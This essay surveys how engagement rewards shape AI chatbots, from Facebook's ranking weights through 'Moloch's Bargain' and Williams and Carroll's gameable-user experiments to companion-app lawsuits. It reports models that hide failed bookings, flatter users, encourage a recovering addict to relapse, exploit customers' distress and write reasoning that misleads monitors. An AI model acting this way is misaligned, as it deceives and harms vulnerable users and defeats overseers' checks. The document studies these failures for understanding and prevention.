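Facebook's staff set the reward for anger by hand. In 2016 the company added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the formula for ranking posts counted each of these reactions five times as much as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that a post had made a stronger impression if a user took the extra step of choosing an emoji.

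Facebook's ranking gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. In late 2017, as the company prepared a major change to how it ranked posts and comments, an employee asked whether this weighting would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, Canal Meio reports. Neither the weighting nor a plain count of comments accounts for what kind of impression a post makes.

In 2018, Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, toxicity and misinformation, including about health, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of such posts, and Facebook eventually cut that weight to zero. Until January 2021, Facebook could also weight a post with live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts. It lowered the limit to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol.

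Critics thought the press had made too much of the "angry" reaction. Techdirt objected that the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The formula therefore gave far more points to "love" in total. But the reactions weren't spread evenly across posts, and a post that infuriated people could still rank above one they mildly liked.

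When Meta, Facebook's parent company, later trained its chatbot on reactions, it used only hearts, so the training did not directly reward making people angry.

### Moloch's Bargain

Twitter and Facebook chose among posts that people had written, whereas El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write posts that an audience would prefer. They use their paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, to mean competitive success that sacrifices safe and honest behaviour.

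They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the elections task, it wrote a short speech based on a candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article, with instructions to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

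Training used 1,024 products, candidates or articles per task. For each one, the model wrote two versions, and 20 audience members simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read both, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. Each audience member had a short biography, and El and Zou's two examples are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers then trained the model on whichever version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. This is training on best-of-N samples, with an N of two. In another training method, the model also learned to predict what audience members had written about the two texts. El and Zou hoped these comments would teach it which parts of a text had worked.

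The training made the models more popular with the simulated audience. On new articles, posts from the Qwen model that had also trained on the reasons beat the untrained Qwen's posts 57.5% of the time (50% would be a tie). Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the texts for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem, and the last column compares the model trained on choices and reasons with the untrained one.

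| Problem | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −28.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +26.8% |
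| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +8.5% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14.0% |

The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation posts increased from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 (1.66% to 4.79%). Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, so Qwen still had fewer than Llama after training.

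The headline figures for sales and elections are less reliable because they combine results from different training runs. In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing. But the sales gain comes from Llama trained on choices alone, which produced only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The 14% figure is for Llama trained on both the choices and the reasons for them.

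#### What counted as disinformation

GPT-4o flagged a text as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In El and Zou's example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave the toll as 80. Such errors matter in news about a massacre, but this one could be careless rounding. The check misses false claims without numbers, and it would flag a true figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

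The simulated audience saw only the posts, not the articles. It could not tell whether a number was invented, so its choices did little to directly reward or penalize accuracy. Invented numbers would become more common if they happened to make posts more appealing and less common if they didn't. This may be why the two models moved in opposite directions.

The audience's choices also can't fully explain Qwen's increase. Even if the audience had always preferred a post with an invented number, choosing between two posts could at most double the share of such posts, from 1.66% to about 3.3%. Qwen ended up at 3.97% or 4.79%. It may have learned a broader habit, such as sounding specific, or the extra training may have made it careless regardless of what the audience preferred. A model trained on randomly chosen posts would have helped separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared the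 trained models only with untrained ones.

#### Which results held up

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, disinformation in posts rose in just one of the four combinations of model and training method, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly on average.

Populist language rose by 14% to 25% in all four combinations, and it had also risen in all four with the first audience. El and Zou defined it as charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model's text called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained models' text described him as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Populist language is the closest thing to outrage that they measured, though it isn't always outraged.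 (Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose every time, though some of the increases were too small to distinguish from noise.) The evidence that an audience's approval can teach a model to sound outraged is therefore more consistent than the evidence for the headline claim about disinformation.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on people. In 925 comparisons between Llama's pitches before and after training, 38 people preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%. The audience simulated by GPT-4o-mini preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation was a decent stand-in for shoppers. But the test didn't show that people liked the misleading parts of the pitches, and it didn't cover posts or speeches. El and Zou note that real users might recognise fabrications and penalise them.

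Viewers in a live chat could correct a false claim within seconds. If the model gives the wrong death toll for a disaster, for example, one viewer might post that it was 78, and fifty others might join in. But if the model is rewarded for chat volume, those fifty-one messages reinforce the mistake.

### Tay

An AI entertainer can also become offensive without being rewarded for it, if users feed it offensive material. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, which already had some 40 million users in China. Within hours, according to eWeek, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft took it offline within days.

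In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability it didn't describe. The company had built filters into Tay, tested it with varied groups of users, and expected it to improve by talking to more people.

Nothing in this account suggests that Tay was rewarded for likes. Its problem resembles Neuro-sama's remark about the Holocaust, which also began with a viewer's message. But a reward could make such an attack much worse, because the outcry would give the bot a high score for repeating the trolls' offensive lines.

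### Viewers can leave

Viewers of an AI streamer can't skip something they dislike without leaving the stream, which should discourage outrage. Twitter can show people an infuriating post without losing them, because they open the site for many reasons and can scroll past the post in a second. If the streamer's character becomes unpleasant, watch time should fall, and subscriptions may fall too.

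Most live chat isn't abusive, either. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) cites an estimate that about 3.82% of messages on Twitch are toxic, although users often evade moderation by using emotes, small pictures that stand in for words. It also cites a study of 36 channels in which larger audiences were associated with more hate messages. A popular AI streamer would therefore have more hostile messages to learn from than a less popular one.

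The freedom to leave protects individual viewers better than it protects the show. Viewers who dislike outrage leave first, and those who remain supply the next round of training data. If the reward is an average per viewer, losing the viewers who dislike outrage can even raise it.

Some people also want hostile material whatever the algorithm does. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the usual feed with random posts for some of them. Those users saw 27% less toxic content, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. They also used the app 35% less, although a random feed removes much else that people enjoy.

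News feeds affect streamers too, because new viewers often discover a show through clips on social media. The French streamers who abused Raphaël Graven knew this. An AI streamer rewarded for new followers could learn to produce moments that spread as clips, even if its regular viewers prefer calmer streams.

The target of the outrage also matters. Viewers have a good reason to leave if a character insults them, but they may enjoy joining her in condemning somebody else. The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked made people feel worse about their opponents and a little better about their own side. A companion app can do something similar in private by agreeing every evening that a user's sister has treated them terribly. The user then has little reason to leave, and the sister can't object because she isn't in the chat.

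## Harm aimed at a small group of users

Williams and Carroll call a person gameable if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback. For example, some users would send hearts to a companion that agrees every evening that their sister is terrible, while others would find it tiresome and rate it badly. When both kinds of people supply the reward, training favours a model that can tell them apart and behave this way only with the gameable users.

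### Why the best policy is selective

Suppose that good replies score 0.5 with everyone, and that harmful replies score 0.9 with gameable users and 0.1 with others. Only 2% of users are gameable. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Score with gameable users | Score with others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies to all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful replies to all | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
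| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.508 |

A model that can tell which users are gameable earns more reward by harming them, however few there are. Otherwise, behaving well earns the most reward until half of all users are gameable.

The average rises by only 0.008. If the score is the share of users who press thumbs-up, a company would need about 61,000 users on each version to have a good chance of detecting the change, and it would then see the change as a rise in satisfaction. But training uses the scores of individual conversations, where the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is large.

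In practice the model has to infer which users are gameable, and with these scores a harmful reply raises the expected score only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. Since only 2% of users are, this takes strong evidence. Suppose 80% of gameable users and 1% of other users say that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. Among 10,000 users, 160 gameable users and 98 others say it, so giving all 258 harmful replies raises the expected score, even though 98 of them are not gameable. If 5% of the others said it, there would be 490 of them, and giving harmful replies to everyone who said it would lower the expected score.

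### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and Carroll tested whether training would produce a policy like this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and created four settings with simulated users.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
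| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. After the chatbot replied, a language model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback that real apps collect. The updated model talked to more users, and the cycle repeated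 until ratings stopped rising.

At first the researchers made all the users gameable. Despite its safety training, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and the behaviour then got worse. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory.

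Some of this resulted from how the researchers designed the settings. In the advice setting, a user who took the risk had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The user in the booking setting is less unusual, because almost anyone who couldn't see the error would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked.

#### When only 2% are gameable

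The researchers then mixed gameable and other users in the therapy setting. The model received notes about each user, much like a companion app's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

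One comparison gave a model trained with 10% gameable users the same message with two different sets of notes about the user. In the message, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small amount would help him get through a week of exhausting shifts. The model tells him that he needs the drug when the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot, but warns him against a relapse when they describe him as open to other ways of handling stress.

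Selecting the highest-scoring conversations helps explain why gameable users still influence training when they are only 2% of the population. In the worked example, a model that already has the selective habit gets its highest scores from these users, so they would supply nearly a third of the top sixteenth of all conversations.

The notes made it almost obvious which users were gameable, so the researchers replaced the description of a gullible person with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, nothing in the opening distinguished the groups, so the model had to rely on the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

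However, half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes guessing much easier. If a model sorted users equally well in a population where 2% were gameable, only about 7% of the users it identified as gameable would be. With the scores in the worked example, harming the users it identified wouldn't increase its expected reward. So the experiments show that the clue can be arbitrary, but not that a weak clue is enough when gameable users are rare.

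Companion apps may well have strong clues about which users are susceptible, because people tell them about their loneliness and the apps store what they say. A model trained on paid raters usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't use them only on the most susceptible.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and Carroll ran publicly available tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and hints at which answer the user believes. Another asks for feedback on a poem, argument or piece of maths, and sometimes adds that the user wrote it. The toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences.

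Training often made no difference to the scores even when every user was gameable, and it made none for the model trained with 2% gameable users. This is unsurprising, since the test questions don't come from a dependent person asking for permission to relapse. Security researchers call a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue a backdoor. Normally an attacker plants it, but here ordinary training on feedback produced one by accident.

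The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings, so the tests had a fair chance of finding it. For instance, the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings.

A company could look for this kind of harm by having another model judge conversations like those used in training. This worked for blatant harm in the therapy and politics settings, but was less reliable for subtle steering. Outside testers would have even more trouble detecting the harm, because they don't know which users to imitate.

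#### Reasons that justify the harm

The researchers also had the model write its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. In the methamphetamine example, it wrote that the man had to keep his job and that the drug was the only way to keep it. It added, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." Usually, though, it justified its reply as good for the user, even when that meant misreading his situation. Williams and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

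The reasons written in the scratchpad may not be what produced the reply. The model had trained without a scratchpad, and the researchers had to tell it repeatedly to question its motives before it gave more than vague answers.

The pattern has since appeared in models trained to reason before answering. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such models towards goals that conflicted with instructions they received later. The models produced plausible excuses for breaking the instructions. A monitoring model that correctly flagged a bad answer when it saw only the answer approved it after also reading the reasoning. A company that relies on a small monitor to catch targeted harm might therefore catch less of it if the monitor also reads the model's reasoning.

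### Two fixes that partly failed

The first attempted fix was to mix public safety data (examples of better and worse replies) into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

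The other fix was to have a small model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and Carroll tried having it judge harm with a plain question, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale. They also tried training against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This kept users from finding out about the error, and it is harder to recognise as dishonest than a false confirmation, which users would have discovered at the airport. The filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions stated that hiding an error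 was deception, yet it let many of these conversations through.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. It removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones could still make the model consistently harmful. A better judge would help with the booking problem but might not help here unless it also rejected mild encouragement, and a filter that strict would remove many conversations that were simply kind.

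### Real users and newer models

These experiments used simulated users and models that are small by today's standards. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, but even the largest of these has only 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm, so the results show immediate flattery and deception rather than a plan that unfolds over weeks.

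The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas Meta's users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand. If 2% of users are gameable and they send hearts as often as anyone else, a million replies would get about 20 hearts from them, and a billion would get about 20,000. A small app might never collect enough feedback to learn the selective policy, while a very popular one could.

Williams and Carroll argue that their results matter as long as a few real people give feedback like this. There is now some evidence that they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the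 user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had already acted on Claude's words and gone against their values, probably because many regretted it.

People who press the thumbs buttons may not be typical, and the data can't show how the same person would have rated a better reply. The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would make disempowering replies more common. For 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 candidates. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so on these prompts the reward model wouldn't have created the problem or corrected it.

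In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. This doesn't measure how many people are gameable, since someone in a crisis may quickly reject flattery and someone with a comfortable life may love it.

#### A partial replication

The closest thing to a replication is by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They simulated therapy conversations with ordinary users and with "biased" ones who were satisfied by bad advice, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversations that users rated highly. On a general deception test, the model deceived in 27.9% of cases after training with ordinary users only, 30.5% when a tenth of the users were biased, 28.8% when a fifth were, and 36.5% when all were. Since the rate was lower with a fifth biased than with a tenth, some of the rise from 27.9%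 to 30.5% is probably noise.

The study supports the idea that feedback from a minority can damage a model. But the damage it measured was a general loss of honesty, and it didn't check whether the model treated the two groups differently. It also found an effect on general tests, where Williams and Carroll mostly found none. Both the tests and the users were different, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

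#### Larger models with a hidden goal

Newer models can adapt their pressure to a weakness that someone mentions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option that the model wouldn't normally recommend. In one case, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Each customer's message had matched versions, such as one where money was extremely tight and one where it wasn't a problem.

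Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for financially comfortable ones, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For the newest Gemini model in the study, both differences were about 20 points. The open models didn't exploit customers who had nobody to talk to more often than those who did, but when models used this isolation against customers, the most common tactic was to offer to be someone they could rely on.

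GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 31% of replies when the instruction stated the objective openly, but it was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money. So making models more capable doesn't inevitably lead to targeting.

In this study, the goal came from written instructions, not from reward. The study shows that models have the skill to behave selectively, but not that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would bring it out. Nobody appears to have published a version of the 2% experiment that uses a model as large as those companies now offer.

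Jiang and colleagues also found that general-purpose models were poor at recognising exploitation. On average, they distinguished it from ordinary sales talk at most 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small detectors trained for the task reached 79% using only the reply. Switching to a newer model as the judge may therefore not fix the filter problem in the booking experiment.

### When a few people supply the money

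With thumbs, each gameable user counts as one user. Donations are different, because a few people supply much of the income.

Suppose an AI streamer has 1,000 viewers. Twenty of them give $20 a night each, and the other 980 average 10 cents, for a total of $498. Suppose also that the twenty are the gameable viewers, and that harmful replies change what people give in the same proportions as the scores in the earlier example. If the streamer sends harmful replies to everyone, the twenty give $36 each and the rest average 2 cents, for a total of about $740, even though 98% of the audience dislikes the replies. If it sends them only to the twenty, the rest still average 10 cents and the total rises to $818.

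So a model trained on donations may not need to tell people apart at all. That matters for a streamer, whose words reach the whole audience at once. Harming everyone pays in this example whenever gameable people supply more than half of the income, however few of them there are. (This ignores the viewers who leave, some of whom might have become big spenders later.)

A streamer can also be somewhat selective about whose messages to answer, and platforms make the likely payers easy to spot. On YouTube, a badge beside a member's name shows how long they have paid for membership. Zhao and colleagues found that on a typical VTuber's channel, 22% of members had sent a paid message, compared with 5% of everyone who chatted. According to Lu and colleagues, Chinese platforms display a ranking of the top gift senders and announce when one of them joins the stream.

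#### Are big spenders gameable?

Research on video games suggests that the biggest spenders only partly overlap with the gameable people, although the example treated them as the same group. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had bought something inside a game in the past year. The top tenth of these buyers accounted for 61.4% of the spending, and they didn't come from richer families than the others. Among these heavy spenders, 14.1% screened positive on a questionnaire for gaming disorder, roughly a loss of control over gaming, compared with 4.2% of the other buyers.

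Heavy spenders were therefore more likely to have a problem, but about six in seven didn't meet the threshold for gaming disorder. Buyers who did meet it supplied 10.3% of all spending. Those who screened positive for gambling disorder supplied 14.7%, although they were only 3.9% of buyers. (The gambling result is shakier, because only 103 pupils had gambled and answered those questions.)

If these young people stand in for gameable users, giving harmful replies to everyone wouldn't be profitable, because this group supplies far less than half of the income. Giving harmful replies only to this group would raise income by about 8% to 12%, using the same proportions as before, whereas the selective policy in the thumbs example raised the average score by only 1.6%. A company would notice an extra 8% of income and would probably approve of whatever caused it.

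The survey can't show whether games cause the overspending or attract people who already have trouble controlling themselves. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* offers a clue from *Heroes of the Storm*, a game that stopped offering loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents. Problem gamblers then spent less in the game, and those with the most severe problems cut back the most, although the result was weaker under stricter statistical tests. Part of their spending seems to have depended on this way of selling, and a model trained on donations might learn an equivalent one.

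Spending is also a poor sign of unhappiness. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, players who paid for loot boxes scored about twice as high on problem gambling as players who didn't, but the two groups had almost the same levels of wellbeing and distress. Someone who gives an AI streamer $500 may be well off and having fun.

There isn't enough evidence to tell whether AI performers harm their largest donors. The published logs of Neuro-sama's streams show how many people paid and what they asked for, but not whether the largest donors could afford it or later regretted it. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been little quantitative research on gifts, even on human streams. No one seems to have published an experiment that
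 tests whether an AI streamer trained on donations treats its biggest donors differently.

Companion apps can single out users more easily because each conversation is private, but a flat subscription limits how much any one person can pay. Selling virtual gifts as well removes that limit.

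## Companion-app incidents, lawsuits and new laws

Conversations with AI companions are private, so outsiders usually see them only when a family gives the chats to a newspaper or files them in court. Several families have done so after a death. Their cases have led to settlements and new laws, but they reveal much less about how the companies trained their models. Lawyers pick the worst passages, companies deny responsibility, and most of the cases so far have ended or stalled before any engineer had to explain in court what a model was rewarded for.

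### The Belgian man and Chai

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported on the suicide of a man it called Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two children. He had become intensely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. His widow showed the newspaper the chats, in which Eliza suggested that he loved her more than his wife and went along with his idea of sacrificing himself for the planet. His widow believes he would still be alive without these conversations, but no court has ruled on whether they caused his death.

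One of Chai's founders told VICE that the company had added a crisis message as soon as it heard about the death, but VICE's reporters still got harmful replies when they tried the app. Another founder said it would be unfair to blame the underlying open model, because Chai itself had made it more emotional, fun and engaging.

That is an unusually direct statement, and Chai's researchers published their experiments with engagement rewards in the same month. There is therefore public evidence that Chai used a reward for keeping people talking, but not that it was used to select the replies Pierre received, since Chai was giving different versions to different users. Choosing among four candidates also has a limited effect. If GPT-J would have produced a jealous line once in a hundred replies, selection could have raised that to at most four in a hundred. This might matter a good deal over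 six weeks of chatting, but the model would have produced some jealous lines without selection too.

### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises her case. Within a month or two of starting on the app, Sewell became withdrawn and had trouble at school. He paid for a monthly subscription and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. The character encouraged him to be involved only with her. According to the police report, the last thing he did was message the character.

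If the journal is quoted fairly, Sewell's use meets both parts of the definition of dependency. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to seem human and keep children on the app. The company disputed her claims. On the day she sued, it announced a pop-up with a crisis line, changes to the model for minors and a notice after an hour of use. Google has said that it played no part in developing Character.AI's products, though it licensed the technology and rehired both founders in 2024.

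Other families followed, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023. They sued in September 2025. *60 Minutes* found that she had told characters on the app 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents. A Texas mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that a chatbot had encouraged her son to injure himself and described killing his parents as an understandable response to screen-time limits. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

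#### The May 2025 ruling

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, partly on First Amendment grounds. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, but only where they concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

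A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the company had done anything wrong. It still matters for training rewards, because a company chooses its reward before any character says anything, and a plaintiff could plausibly argue that the reward is therefore part of the product's design.

That argument never went to trial. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 and agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are confidential. The families may have got what they wanted, but the public lost its best chance of seeing Character.AI's training records.

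#### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

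The allegations behind that phrase are mostly about the product. Coleman says the company creates new characters to match demand, records session lengths, and uses that data to personalise the product and make money. He also says it used people's chats to fine-tune its model without their consent. If so, users' words became training text, but this doesn't mean their engagement was used as a reward. The same is true of the chat logs from Neuro-sama's streams.

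The complaint does mention reinforcement learning, in an argument about Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Coleman argues that the law doesn't protect Character.AI, because the company controls the training, the filters and the "reinforcement-learning protocols", and the chatbot's words are therefore the company's own. He doesn't say there what the protocols reward.

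The January version had many passages blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, and the newly visible passages that Horwitz describes are examples of chats from 2025. One character insulted a user who felt bad about their looks and urged them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. A third mocked a user for being mentally ill, according to the user's message to the company's help centre. Kentucky says some of the users were children, but the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

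Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, and has said in the past that it prioritises users' safety. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies from the app and couldn't. This is mildly reassuring about the app in October 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2025, because the company has since added safeguards and Oberoi could try only a few of its millions of characters.

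#### Bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a form of bankruptcy that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its debts or sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and warns that the app will close if nobody makes a suitable offer. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million. The filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer laws, but would have to wait with other creditors for any money.

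It is still unclear what will happen to the users' chats. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its chat histories, on condition that the records can be transferred without asking users again. The $20 million and $10 million figures may be for different sets of assets. A buyer would get years of conversations and records of how people behaved on the app, which could be used to train the kind of reward model that Chai built.

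Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case two days later, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the states' conditions for a sale. A buyer would have to let users delete their data first, and could not train on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to. The states also note that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced in October 2025, is voluntary, so a new owner could drop it. The notice reserves the states' right to object later and doesn't bind anyone yet.

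### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They later added a claim that the company had weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people engaged, in part by instructing the model not to end such conversations.

OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 court filing, it said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. The company had written in August that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend on it, and cares more about whether they do what they came to do.

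Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April, so the thumbs reward added in that update can't have contributed to his death. The rule his parents object to would also be a written instruction rather than a reward, although a company can train a model to follow its instructions.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Allan Brooks, who believed for three weeks that he had discovered a new mathematics, brought one of the other three. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI made GPT-4o emotionally immersive and flattering to maximise engagement. OpenAI's account of the April update offers some support, because it accepts that rewarding thumbs-up ratings probably increased flattery. The support is only partial because those ratings measure approval, not the time users spent with GPT-4o or their attachment to it, which are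 the subject of the suits.

States have since sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors blame a "reckless pursuit of profit".

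OpenAI answered that it has strong protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

The states are relying on consumer protection law, as they did in litigation that won $942 million from Meta. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents the case as being about deception over ChatGPT's safety. This approach may make it easier for states to win without settling the question about training, because a state that shows the company misled people about safety doesn't have to show why the model behaved as it did.

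News reports and official statements on these cases from mid-October 2026 mention no ruling that a chatbot company was liable for a user's death or dependency. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI were pending then.

### How much the incidents reveal about rewards

A death after heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. About 14 per 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among a million people with that average risk, about 140 would die by suicide in a year even if the apps they used had no effect. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, and lonely or depressed people may be especially likely to seek out a companion. The chats are better evidence because they show what the character said and how the person responded.

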